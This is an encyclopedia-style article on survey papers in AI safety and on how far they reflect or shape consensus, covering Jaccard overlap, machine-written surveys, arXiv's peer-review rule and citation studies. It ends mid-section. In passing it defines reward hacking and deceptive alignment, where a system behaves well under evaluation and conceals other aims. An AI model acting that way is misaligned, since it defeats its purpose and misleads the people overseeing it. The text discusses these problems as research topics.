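# Survey papers and consensus in AI safety research

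## What survey papers do, and what agreement in a field would look like

A survey paper, or review article, summarises and organises existing research instead of reporting new results. Surveys in artificial intelligence (AI) typically sort a body of work into categories, describe the main contributions in each and end with a list of unsolved problems. Surveys of safe and trustworthy AI have multiplied since about 2022. They may have brought researchers closer to shared definitions and a shared list of open problems, or spread incompatible ways of framing the subject. The difference matters to students choosing what to work on and to officials who want to know what experts agree about.

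Four names for the subject are common. *AI safety* usually means research on preventing AI systems from causing harm, especially severe harm. *AI alignment* is the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, a definition from *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). *Trustworthy AI* refers to properties that let people rely on a system, such as robustness (working properly under unusual or hostile conditions) and security, and often fairness. *AI ethics* centres on fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms that AI already causes.

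Researchers dispute all four meanings. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists alignment alongside robustness as part of machine learning (ML) safety, whereas Ji and colleagues count robustness among the aims of alignment. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) reserves "trustworthy" for systems that function reliably and securely, puts fairness under "responsible AI", and notes that the field has no unified concept of AI safety for language models.

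### Kinds of overview paper

Selection and judgement matter in a survey as much as coverage. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) expect a good survey to propose a new taxonomy, criticise the best current work, identify open challenges and credit both founding and recent papers accurately. Survey readers include newcomers and specialists from other fields. In *Creative Destruction*, the sociologists McMahan and McFarland (2021) compare writing a survey to translation, because the writer decides which ideas mattered and how they relate. The resulting account is not necessarily neutral.

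A tutorial has the narrower purpose of teaching one topic. The editors of the engineering journal IEEE Communications Surveys & Tutorials ask tutorial writers for a short, carefully chosen list of references, and survey writers for a comprehensive bibliography that follows a topic from its beginnings to the present.

A systematic review answers a clearly stated question using explicit methods. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) provides a 27-item checklist for reporting one. Reviewers should state their rules for including and excluding studies, name every database, present the full search strategy and say how many people screened each record. Readers can then see what the reviewers left out and why. *Systematic vs. Narrative Reviews in Sport and Exercise Psychology* describes a narrative review as one that interprets and criticises a literature to build an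 argument, with or without fixed inclusion rules.

AI surveys can fall between the two. Chen and colleagues describe theirs as a systematic review, and two of them independently screened titles and abstracts against explicit criteria. But they give only examples of the databases they searched and don't list their predefined keywords. This falls short of the PRISMA checklist, although Page and colleagues wrote it mainly for health research.

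A research agenda proposes which problems a field should work on. The best-known example in AI safety is by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, who concentrated on accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed systems. They named five problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects;
- avoiding reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective and defeats the purpose;
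- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when humans can check its work only occasionally;
- safe exploration, so that a system does not do serious damage while it learns;
- robustness to distributional shift, when a system meets conditions unlike those of its training.

The paper is also partly a survey. Amodei and colleagues reviewed earlier work at length on safe exploration and distributional shift, where there was plenty. They found less on side effects and reward hacking, so they concentrated on defining those problems and suggesting possible approaches. Many surveys also combine review with proposals when they end with future directions. Such a list may be a proposal, even if readers take it as a description of what the field thinks.

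Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned an official synthesis report, which became the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Its stated tasks include identifying where scientists agree and where they differ. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a consolidated draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers kept full discretion over the content and made no specific policy recommendations.

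This process exposes a text to far more criticism than an ordinary survey receives. But the report is not a signed statement of consensus, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or adviser.

### A short chronology

Amodei and colleagues published their agenda in 2016, when there was relatively little work to survey. Hendrycks and colleagues followed in 2021 with what they called a new roadmap. In October 2023, Ji and colleagues posted a survey of alignment intended to be comprehensive and friendly to beginners, with a website of tutorials and reading lists that they promised to keep current.

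Surveys of language-model safety came next. Chen and colleagues posted one in 2024, and *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 900 papers. By then, the preprint server arXiv was receiving so many computer science surveys that it began to require peer review before posting them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) extended the coverage from language models to image and video generators.

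During 2026 attention moved to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) appeared in April, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) in May, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) in August, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) in September.

### Three senses of consensus

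Researchers can agree on what terms mean, on which problems are open, or on which work is central. A field may have any one of these kinds of agreement without the others.

A field agrees on its terms when separate groups give the same label to the same system or paper. Identical wording in their definitions is weaker evidence, because two groups can both write "in line with human values" and then include quite different research under the phrase. Using one word for several things, or several words for one thing, is evidence against agreement. Both occur in research on AI agents. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* warns that some papers may describe similar systems as assistants, copilots or planners without using the word "agent", while others may use the word for systems outside the survey's definition. A literature search for "agent" can therefore miss relevant work.

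If a field agreed on its open problems, independent groups asked separately would name mostly the same problems and rank them similarly, even if they disagreed entirely about solutions. Lists that barely overlapped, even after accounting for differences in terminology, would be evidence against agreement.

Papers that list the same open problem may mean different things by it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used "scalable oversight" to mean getting a system to respect aspects of its objective that require too many resources to evaluate frequently. Ten years later, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* also lists scalable oversight as unsolved, but uses the term for oversight that stays effective when agents evaluate faster than humans and have broader knowledge. The problems are clearly related, but a solution to the first might not solve the second. The 2026 paper also lists the lack of precise definitions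 of alignment for agents as an open problem.

Agreement on central literature means that researchers across the field start from the same works. Co-citation, the link between two papers that a third paper cites together, can show whether they do. In a field with a common core, many papers cite the same few works together, while in a divided field, papers form clusters with few links between them. McMahan and McFarland count canonical citations and agreed terminology among the things that let researchers feel they are on the same page. But citations measure attention, and people also cite work they reject, so two camps can share a canon and disagree about what it proves.

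### Measuring overlap

Jaccard similarity gives a simple number for how far two lists agree. It divides the number of items that the lists share by the number of distinct items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J runs from 0, when the lists share nothing, to 1, when they are identical. Suppose one survey lists reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift as open problems. Another lists reward hacking, scalable oversight, robustness and deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under evaluation and conceals other aims. The surveys share two of six distinct problems, so J = 2/6, or about 0.33. If the person comparing them decides that "robustness" and "distributional shift" name the same problem, the lists share three of five, and J nearly doubles to 0.6.

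Reference lists mostly avoid this problem, because a cited paper is the same paper wherever it appears, but their lengths still affect the score. If all 50 references in one survey also appear among another survey's 200, the score is only 0.25. When two lists are the same length and share a fraction p of their items, J = p/(2 − p), so a score of 0.5 means that two-thirds of each list also appears in the other.

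High overlap between surveys can also arise without agreement. Lin and colleagues compared computer science surveys on similar topics and found Jaccard scores below 0.3 before 2022 and above 0.5 afterwards. They suspect the scores rose because language models drafted some of the surveys and drew on the same prominent papers. But they sampled only several papers for each year, from computer science in general, and they call high overlap an indicator that warrants further examination rather than proof. The rise could also reflect rapidly growing agreement about which papers matter. Until someone separates the two explanations, a rising score is poor evidence of consensus.

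### Division of labour and fragmentation

Different framings can be useful. Specialists in privacy and in reward hacking need different categories, and each group will probably make more progress by ignoring most of what the other reads. McMahan and McFarland note that tight-knit research areas can be highly productive for this reason, but can also become inaccessible to outsiders.

Some overviews make clear what they omit and roughly where readers can find it. Yang and colleagues cover only models that people use as the developers intended, and leave deliberate misuse to a separate literature. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 international report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a United Nations scientific panel with a broader scope. They dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered.

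A field becomes fragmented when researchers can no longer translate between its classification schemes. The disagreement over whether robustness is part of alignment or a separate category looks minor by this test, because one sentence is enough to explain how the two schemes correspond, and the same papers are easy to find under either. It would become serious if researchers on each side stopped finding the other's results, solved the same problem twice under two names, or gave officials incompatible answers about whether a system is safe. Counting frameworks therefore can't show how fragmented a field is, since ten schemes with clear equivalents may do less damage than two that use the same words for different things.

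### Rival hypotheses

McMahan and McFarland describe several views of how a review affects its field. The traditional view is that it simply summarises important results. Other scholars stress "black-boxing", in which settled knowledge becomes something outsiders can use without examining how researchers arrived at it. McMahan and McFarland see a review as closer to a subway map, which highlights some landmarks, draws the lines between them and omits the rest. If reviews only summarise, surveys of AI safety merely reflect the state of the field. If reviews work more like maps, these surveys could consolidate the field if most researchers adopt the same map, or split it if each group adopts its own.

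| Hypothesis | What should follow influential surveys | Surveyed topics compared with similar topics that lack surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys consolidate the field | Terms, problem lists and citations converge across groups | More convergence |
| Surveys split the field | Each survey's readers converge with one another and diverge from other readers | More divergence between groups |
| Surveys reflect the field | Existing trends continue | No difference |

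A beginner-friendly survey can consolidate a field because newcomers who start with it learn the same vocabulary and reading list, and use both in their own papers.

The argument that surveys divide a field rests on incentives. Lin and colleagues want reviewers to ask whether a survey offers new insights or a meaningful taxonomy. This is a sensible guard against repetition, but it rewards new taxonomies over the reuse of old ones, so survey writers emphasize what is new in their work. Wang and colleagues compare their survey with 25 earlier ones in a table where only theirs is marked as covering every stage of a model's life. Chen and colleagues do the same with 11 earlier surveys. They also introduce their own framework in response to the lack of a unified concept of AI safety. This helps if others adopt it, but otherwise it adds another competing framework.

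One reason to think surveys merely reflect a field is that they appear after the work they describe. The survey Yang and colleagues published in February 2026 covers literature available up to May 2025. Researchers may agree on a term, or disagree about it, well before any survey reports it.

Each of these hypotheses can hold for different surveys or for different senses of consensus. For example, a popular survey might standardise a reading list but leave definitions as contested as before. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers would need measurements from before and after a survey appeared, and a comparison group of similar topics that had no survey. No known study has done this for AI safety. Timing alone is weak evidence, because surveys surged as language models spread, and language models also changed what researchers worked on and how they wrote. Surveys can also be hard to date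 because they are revised after they are posted. Chen and colleagues first posted their survey in 2024, and its current version discusses the international report of February 2026.

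## Counts and audits of the new surveys

There is no known count of AI safety surveys, so the evidence on growth comes from computer science as a whole. Lin and colleagues searched arXiv for computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy" in the title, and found 10,063. They ran these through a detector, a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. They also looked for authors who posted more than three surveys in one month with fewer than two collaborators, which they consider a strong sign of machine-written text.

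The number of surveys, the detector scores and the number of suspicious authors all rose, and they began rising faster around 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lin and colleagues cite the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data, as an example of crowding. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and during the next year, more than five reviews of it appeared within about a month.

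Surveys of language models had already become so numerous that newcomers were struggling to sift through them. To help, *Understanding Survey Paper Taxonomy about Large Language Models via Graph Representation Learning* (Zhuang and Kennington, 2024) collected 144 surveys from July 2021 to January 2024 and sorted them into 16 categories.

### The surveys' share of the literature

A title search would count a paper about code review or a questionnaire for programmers as a survey, and would miss a survey with an unusual title. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) instead used a language model to classify papers from their titles and abstracts. On 140 hand-labelled papers, the model scored 92% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed surveys and false positives. They applied it to a sample of 500 computer science papers a month and scaled the results up to arXiv's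 full output.

| Year | Reviews and position papers | Other computer science papers | Reviews' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,276 | 69,182 | 9.5% |
| 2024 | 9,558 | 94,343 | 9.2% |
| 2025 | 12,133 | 141,775 | 7.9% |

These estimates for 2023 and 2024 alone add up to 16,834, well above the five-year total from the title search. The gap is partly because Elazar and Antoniak also count position papers, which argue for a view, but the title search probably missed many surveys too.

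Reviews grew by two-thirds between 2023 and 2025, but other papers doubled, so reviews became a smaller share of what computer scientists posted. This is surprising because complaints about a flood of surveys were loudest in those years. The estimates start in 2023, so the share may have risen around 2022, when the title count first steepened. Lin and colleagues do not compare their count with arXiv's overall growth. *SurveyX* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that arXiv went from 186,339 papers in 2022 to 285,174 in 2024. Surveys could therefore have increased by half in those two years without gaining any share.

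Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, found a different pattern in journals. Across almost 17 million articles from 2000 to 2024, the share of reviews rose in most of the 23 fields they studied. Computer science had one of the fastest increases, at about 4–5% a year, a rate that doubles the share in roughly 16 years. This slow rise began long before language models could write, and it is compatible with a falling share of reviews on arXiv, where the number of ordinary papers grew very rapidly.

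Surveys have multiplied, but most of their recent surge on arXiv reflects growth in papers of every kind. This matters when judging whether surveys changed the field, because the research they describe was growing at least as fast. Readers still have more papers to read without more time to read them.

### How much of the writing is automatic

Detector scores are weak evidence for claims about machine-written surveys. Lin and colleagues checked their result with two other detectors, and scores on both grew faster after ChatGPT, rising 31% and 71% from 2022 to 2023, compared with 11% and 19% the year before. But the scores also rose 23% and 16% from 2020 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Something other than chatbots was raising them, perhaps a change in topics or writing style.

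Elazar and Antoniak measured this kind of error directly. One of their two methods, the Alpha estimator, infers how much of a collection is machine-written from the adjectives it contains. When they applied it to computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, it attributed 13.1% of reviews to language models, but only 1.9% of other papers. Survey prose apparently resembles chatbot prose even when people write it. They corrected for this with a standard formula:

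adjusted share = (raw share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

A raw estimate of 30% for reviews, for example, becomes (0.30 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131), or about 19%.

After the correction, the estimate still rose between 2023 and 2025, from 12.9% to 28.2% for computer science reviews and from 6.2% to 18.9% for other papers. Their other method, a commercial detector called Pangram, raised no false alarms on the older papers. It showed a steeper rise, flagging 7.4% of reviews in 2023 and 43.3% in 2025, although the counts they give elsewhere work out to 39% for 2025.

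These figures come from titles and abstracts. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58% of them, including 33 of the 65 reviews among them. Many authors seem to use a model for the abstract and write much of the rest themselves. Detectors also can't distinguish a survey that a model drafted from one that a non-native speaker asked a model to polish. The evidence suggests that by 2025 between a quarter and two-fifths of computer science reviews had abstracts with heavy AI involvement, and that a smaller share were machine-written throughout.

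The test for suspicious authors counts people who post several surveys in a month. That number will rise as more people post surveys, so the trend should be measured as a share of all survey authors. Single-author papers have also become more common across arXiv, rising from 11.14% of all papers in the third quarter of 2025 to 17.01% a year later, according to *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026). A lack of collaborators will therefore be weak evidence for anyone who repeats the test on 2026 data.

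### What is missing for AI safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, comes closest to counting the field's surveys. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* counts about 30,000 English-language AI safety articles over five years, but does not count surveys separately. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* describes the field as growing fast but still a very small part of AI research.

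If surveys were as common in AI safety as in computer science generally, between 2,400 and 2,900 of those 30,000 articles would be surveys. This is only a guess, because the share varies widely between subjects. Elazar and Antoniak found that reviews and position papers made up 2.4% of arXiv papers in computer vision, 5.7% in machine learning, 15.8% in artificial intelligence and 49.2% in Computers and Society. Safety researchers post in several of these categories.

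Elazar and Antoniak also report that 59.7% of papers on the topic "Safety Research" were reviews or position papers, the highest share of any topic. But the label comes from OpenAlex, a general catalogue of scholarly work, and may cover safety at work or in transport as well as the safety of AI, so the figure can't be used as a count of AI safety surveys. Wang and colleagues list 25 earlier surveys as rivals to their own, which shows little more than that dozens exist. Nobody can yet say whether the number of AI safety surveys has grown faster than AI safety research itself.

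### Why researchers write surveys

Surveys tend to be cited more than ordinary articles. Smyth and Cunningham divided each article's citation count by the average for its field and year, so an article with average citations scores 1. The median ordinary article scored 0.44, the median narrative review 0.66 and the median systematic review 0.90. These medians are below 1 because a few highly cited articles pull up the average. Some citations of a survey may replace citations of the papers it reviews, which would reduce the credit those papers receive but not the credit the survey's author receives.

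The advantage has shrunk for systematic reviews, from 1.04 in 2000–2009 to 0.86 in 2015–2024. Smyth and Cunningham think overproduction is the likely cause, since software for producing such reviews spread in the same period. For narrative reviews, the advantage grew from 0.60 to 0.69. AI surveys mostly resemble narrative reviews, so the incentive to write one was probably still there when chatbots arrived. Writing one also brings a small chance of a very large reward, since narrative reviews are 2.3% of all the articles but more than 8% of the most-cited 1%.

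Readers also have good reasons to want surveys. Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), and nobody can follow even a narrow subject at this pace without help. But each survey is also another paper to read, and a sixth survey on the same topic offers little extra guidance for the added reading.

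Language models then reduced the labour. Smyth and Cunningham cite Cao and colleagues, who used them to reproduce 12 Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews of medical evidence) in two days and estimated that traditional methods would take 12 work-years. Narrative reviews may be even easier to automate, because they have no fixed method. Smyth and Cunningham counted words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "underscores", in abstracts from 2024. Among the papers with the strongest signal in each field, narrative reviews scored higher than ordinary papers, and systematic reviews scored lower. The differences are small, but they are consistent with people using chatbots most for the types of paper with the loosest rules.

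Lin and colleagues point out that conferences, where much computer science research first appears, typically do not welcome surveys. Authors therefore turned to arXiv, which accepted surveys without peer review until late 2025.

### How an automatic survey writer works

SurveyX, the system that Liang and colleagues built, shows how far the process can run without a human writer. The user supplies a topic and some initial keywords. The system then works in six stages:

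1. **Search.** It looks for papers in a database of 2.6 million arXiv papers and through Google Scholar. It groups the abstracts by meaning, extracts a possible new keyword from each group, and adds the one that best balances closeness to the topic against difference from the keywords it already has. It repeats this until it has 1,000 papers.
2. **Filtering.** An embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, ranks the abstracts by their similarity to the topic. A language model then discards papers that still look irrelevant.
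3. **Extraction.** The language model fills in a template for each remaining paper with its key information. Liang and colleagues call the result an attribute tree.
4. **Outline.** The model writes the main headings from what it absorbed in training. For the subheadings, it first notes what each paper could contribute, then groups these notes. It removes duplicate subheadings and reassigns the rest to the main headings.
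5. **Drafting.** It writes one subsection at a time, using the notes and consulting the other subsections for consistency.
6. **Revision.** For each paragraph, it retrieves relevant attribute trees, removes citations that do not fit, adds better ones and polishes the prose. It also builds figures and tables from templates and reuses figures from the papers.

The outline stage matters most for consensus. Liang and colleagues found that the model could write main headings of human quality from its training alone, so the system does not use the papers for this step. The top level of the classification will therefore tend to follow divisions already common in the training data. Two people who request a survey of the same topic will probably get similar main headings, even if the system finds different papers for each.

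### Machine and human surveys compared

Liang and colleagues compared SurveyX with human-written surveys from arXiv on 20 topics. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the content out of five. Citation recall measures how often the cited papers fully support a statement, and citation precision measures how often a citation is relevant. The simple method in the table gives a language model the abstracts of the same papers and asks it to write a survey.

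| Measure | Simple method | SurveyX | Human surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4.40 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| Structure | 3.66 | 4.91 | 4.95 |
| Synthesis | 3.82 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
| Critical analysis | 2.82 | 4.05 | 4.38 |
| Citation recall | 68.8% | 85.2% | 86.3% |
| Citation precision | 62.0% | 78.1% | 77.8% |

SurveyX nearly matched the human writers on structure and citations. It fell further behind on critical analysis and synthesis (connecting separate studies into a larger picture), which are the main reasons to read a survey instead of a list of abstracts.

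The scores are probably generous. GPT-4o both wrote the surveys and judged them, and the human surveys received perfect marks for coverage, so the scale could not show any difference above that level. Human judges gave lower scores overall, especially for structure, but they also placed SurveyX between human writers and AutoSurvey, an earlier automatic system.

The references differed more. SurveyX's lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.55 with the human lists. If the lists were equally long, about 71% of the references in each also appeared in the other. A language model rated 95% of the human writers' references as relevant to the topic, but only 77% of SurveyX's. The arXiv database presumably contained the human surveys, which could have raised the overlap.

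Lin and colleagues summarise a less favourable comparison published with SurveyForge, another automatic survey writer from 2025. By their account, machine-written surveys had disordered outlines that did not reflect how their fields fit together, and often read like unorganised lists. They also missed influential papers and cited obscure ones too often.

The two results are fairly easy to reconcile. SurveyX's structure score fell from 4.91 to 3.80 without its outline procedure, close to the simple method's score, and its citation recall fell from 85% to 55% without the revision stage. A careless author with a chatbot skips both steps, so poor surveys on arXiv are not evidence that good automatic ones are impossible. SurveyX used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and later models would probably do better.

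### Complaints about quality

Lin and colleagues' audit of suspicious surveys found classifications copied from earlier sources, sometimes from Wikipedia. Several surveys of vision transformers, a type of model that processes images, had much the same sections on architectures and applications. Some surveys cited papers that do not exist, and a few contained stray chatbot phrases about being a language model or having a knowledge cutoff. Many did not clearly identify open problems, which could lead students to believe nothing was left to explore.

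The audit shows that these faults occur, but Lin and colleagues do not report what proportion of surveys had each one. They also did not ask judges to compare older and newer surveys without knowing which was which. People copied classifications and wrote dull surveys before 2022 too. The most useful figure, though it comes from a selected sample, is the similarity between abstracts on related topics, which rose from 0.60 in 2022 to 0.84 in 2023 and then fell slightly to 0.80 in 2024.

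The complaint about copied classifications matters most to anyone trying to measure consensus, because matching headings can mislead in the same way as the overlapping reference lists that Lin and colleagues found. If ten surveys of AI safety take their categories from the same model, they count as one judgement rather than ten, just as ten newspapers that print the same agency report count as one source. Matching surveys are evidence of agreement only if their writers could have reached different conclusions.

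Scientific writing in general has become more uniform in this way. *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compared more than 26,000 papers from eight fields, including machine learning, with samples of work from the preceding five years. The samples were kept the same size so that growth in the literature would not create extra matches. The average share of a paper's text that closely resembled recent work rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers contained at least one such passage. Only about 5% of the matching pairs had a detectable citation between them, so most of the resemblance does not come from writers openly building on one another.

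Doron-Arad and Mossel did not study surveys separately. The increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and they think language models may have accelerated it. Their result still makes it risky to infer agreement from similar wording.

Uniform surveys could still lead to real agreement later, if newcomers use the shared categories in their own research. The field would then have converged on those categories because they were the model's default, whether or not anyone had checked that they were good.

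### arXiv's rule on surveys

arXiv's peer-review requirement, announced on 31 October 2025 in *Attention Authors*, covers both surveys and position papers in computer science. Authors have to prove that a journal or conference has accepted the paper, and without proof arXiv will probably reject it, The Decoder reported. Ordinary research papers remain exempt. 404 Media corrected a story that suggested a wider ban.

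arXiv's explanation was that submissions had surged, many of the new reviews and position papers were AI-generated, and volunteer moderators were struggling to cope. Submissions had risen in every field, but the increase was particularly pronounced in computer science, according to arXiv's statement in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*.

The notice did not include figures, and Elazar and Antoniak's estimates only partly support it. Reviews were more likely than other papers to show signs of AI writing, but there were far fewer of them, so they made up only 11–15% of the AI-flagged computer science papers in 2025. Depending on the detector, 3,400 to 4,800 reviews were flagged, compared with almost 27,000 other papers. Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. This may be too harsh, because they could only study papers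 that arXiv had posted. Moderators also spend time on papers that they reject, and reviews may be more common among those.

The rule could affect nearly half of the papers in Computers and Society, but only 2–3% of those in computer vision. Moderators will also find it harder to tell which papers on the social effects of AI the rule covers, because these papers often combine argument, review and evidence.

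Early-career authors probably have the most to lose. Peer review can take months, and few conferences accept surveys. An established researcher can wait or circulate a draft among colleagues, but a doctoral student may need a public paper before the next job application. This effect is plausible, but no one has measured it. Elazar and Antoniak report that Pangram flagged signs of AI writing in 11% of abstracts by authors with short citation records and 7% of abstracts by those with long ones. However, these figures cover all papers, so they don't show who writes the surveys. Elazar and Antoniak also found errors in 9 of the 20 author profiles they checked.

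A more theoretical objection is that peer review may remove disagreement. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a literature in which some authors rely on AI for their conclusions. Suppose that the AI is wrong about a question, and that a share s of papers repeat its answer. The other papers are careful, and each reaches the right answer with probability q. Reviewers accept every paper that agrees with the AI, but accept one that contradicts it only with probability r. Correct papers outnumber wrong ones when

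(1 − s)qr > s + (1 − s)(1 − q)

which simplifies to

s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r))

If careful papers are right 80% of the time and reviewers accept every paper, most accepted papers are right as long as fewer than 37.5% repeat the AI. If reviewers reject half of the papers that contradict the AI, the limit drops to about 17%. An open preprint server keeps the dissenting papers available, and the model implies that arXiv's rule removes this advantage for surveys. How much this matters depends on the model's assumption that reviewers penalise dissent. Careful reviewers might mostly reject the copied surveys instead.

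There is little data on the rule's effects in 2026. Elazar and Antoniak's figures end in December 2025, when the rule had been in force for less than two months, so their estimates are projections. The rule did not solve arXiv's wider problem. The 40,363 submissions in September 2026 were a record, and Boboris reports that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv therefore limited how much anyone can submit, in any field, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. Avasthi (2026), a critic of both measures, gives the limit as two submissions a month and three active at a time, and objects that volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record. The limit prevents the pattern that Lin and colleagues found suspicious, in which one person submits more than three surveys in a month. But a paper counts only against its submitter, as *Recent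 Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* points out, so a team can still spread its surveys across several members.

Surveys are still appearing, including the four on AI agents from 2026. Under the rule, new computer science surveys posted to arXiv since November 2025 should all have passed peer review first, so a fall in their number would not necessarily mean that researchers were writing fewer. Researchers could be waiting for reviewers or posting their surveys elsewhere.

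## Citation studies of review articles in other sciences

Surveys can become more common without changing what researchers read or cite. Testing whether they have an effect requires tracking citations to the papers a survey covers, before and after it appears. McMahan and McFarland did this across a wide range of other sciences, in the largest known study of the question.

The study covered about 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. It counted only the 6,495 articles in Annual Reviews journals, such as the Annual Review of Entomology, as reviews. These articles carry unusual authority because the journals' editors invite recognised experts to sum up a subject. Reviews in other journals stayed in the comparison group, which should make the effect of reviews look smaller than it is.

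### Citations after a review

An article's citations usually peak about five years after publication and then decline, so simply comparing citations before and after a review would partly measure ageing. McMahan and McFarland instead fitted a model that predicts each article's citations year by year, with a separate curve for each article's rise and decline. The model also adjusts for the journal's standing, the subject, the article's length and how often the article could plausibly have been cited by a review but wasn't. It then estimates how far the curve shifts after a review cites the article, not counting citations from the reviews themselves.

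After its first review, an average article receives about 11% fewer citations in every later year. McMahan and McFarland put the loss at about 30% after a third review, but their own formula gives about 21%. The model enters n reviews as log₂(1 + n), which is 1 after one review and 2 after three. With their coefficient of −0.119, the multiplier after three reviews is exp(−0.119 × 2) = 0.79. The loss would be 30% if the model used n instead of log₂(1 + n).

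Among articles that reviews did cite, the losses are much larger. The median multiplier is 0.617, so an article that would otherwise get ten citations a year would get about six. Roughly 30% of these articles gain citations, and about one in eight of those more than doubles its total.

The 11% and the near-40% differ because they describe different groups. The smaller figure is an average over the whole sample, and most articles in it were never cited in an Annual Review. Those articles contain no information about the effect of a review, and in this kind of model they pull the estimated average towards zero. The larger figure comes from reviewed articles alone. When McMahan and McFarland let the effect vary only between journals, they estimated an average loss of about a third. The larger figure is therefore more relevant to an author whose paper has just been cited in an Annual Review.

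The loss probably occurs because writers with limited space cite the review instead of several papers it covers. But an earlier study, *The kiss of death?* (Lachance, Poirier and Larivière, 2014), followed biomedical papers from 1990 that a review first cited in 1992 or 1995, and found no significant change in the yearly share of their lifetime citations after the review.

Both results could be right if invited articles by leading experts replace the papers they cite but routine reviews do not. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) offers some support for this. It scores 1.17 million reviews for disruptiveness, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing its sources. Reviews in general scored below chance, which suggests that they add to earlier work without replacing it, but influential reviews often replaced the papers they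 cited. Reviews scored above chance on an older index, so the finding depends partly on the formula.

### From clusters to a hub

McMahan and McFarland then asked how the cited papers relate to one another. For each review, they drew a co-citation network of the works in its reference list, in which the link between two works grows stronger with every paper that cites both. They used two measures to compare the links formed in the seven years before the review with those formed in the seven years after.

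*Path length* is the average distance between works. A link's length is 1 divided by the number of papers that cite both works, so two works cited together by ten papers are 0.1 apart. If two works have no direct link, their distance is the length of the shortest route through other works. *Clustering* measures how often links form triangles. If papers cite work A with B and also with C, a triangle forms when papers also cite B with C.

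Both measures depend on how many works a network contains and how often people cite them. McMahan and McFarland therefore compared each value with its average in 100 random networks, where every work kept the same total strength of links:

score = log(observed value / average value in random networks)

A score of zero means the network is no different from one formed by chance. A negative path score means the works are closer together than expected by chance.

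Suppose a field has three groups of three papers. Writers who cite one group cite its three papers together and ignore the other groups. A tenth paper is relevant to all three groups, and writers cite it alongside one paper from each. Then a review presents the three groups as a single subject and uses the tenth paper to connect them. Later writers cite the tenth paper with each of the other nine, and no longer cite those nine with one another.

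| | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Links within the three groups | 9 | 0 |
| Links to the tenth paper | 3 | 9 |
| Average path length (each link counted as 1) | 2.53 | 1.80 |
| Clustering | 0.50 | 0 |

Every other paper is now linked only to the tenth, so any two papers are at most two steps apart, but the links within each of the original clusters are gone. Real networks change much less than this.

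Papers that bridge clusters gain because they are useful to anyone describing the whole topic. A reviewer needs them to connect the groups, and later writers who want one or two citations for the subject can cite the same papers. McMahan and McFarland tested this on about 590,000 cited works, measuring each work's centrality by how often writers cited it alongside other central works. Bridging works tended to become more central even without an Annual Review, and a review strengthened this tendency by about a quarter. The works that benefited most were bridging works that were already central. A work in the top 5% on both measures gained about a tenth of a standard deviation more in centrality than a similar work in an area without an Annual Review.

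Works that were already highly cited got no extra benefit from a review, and neither did the reviewers' own papers, although reviewers cited themselves unusually often.

Clancy, who writes the research newsletter New Things Under the Sun, describes one of McMahan and McFarland's examples, a 1997 Annual Review of models that combine climate science with economics and policy. In the seven years before the review, the papers it cited had formed separate clusters on regional policy, uncertainty and climate modelling. One paper had few citations, but writers had cited it alongside papers from two of the clusters. In the seven years after the review, that paper became the hub of a single dense network. McMahan and McFarland chose this case to illustrate their result, so it is not further evidence.

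### How much of the change comes from the review

Young fields may become more cohesive on their own, and editors may commission a review just as this happens. To control for this, McMahan and McFarland matched about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with articles published elsewhere whose references formed networks of similar size, density, path length and clustering. They also accounted for how old the references were, how many citations the works already had and how often authors cited themselves.

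The table gives the change in areas with an Annual Review relative to the comparison areas, in standard deviations.

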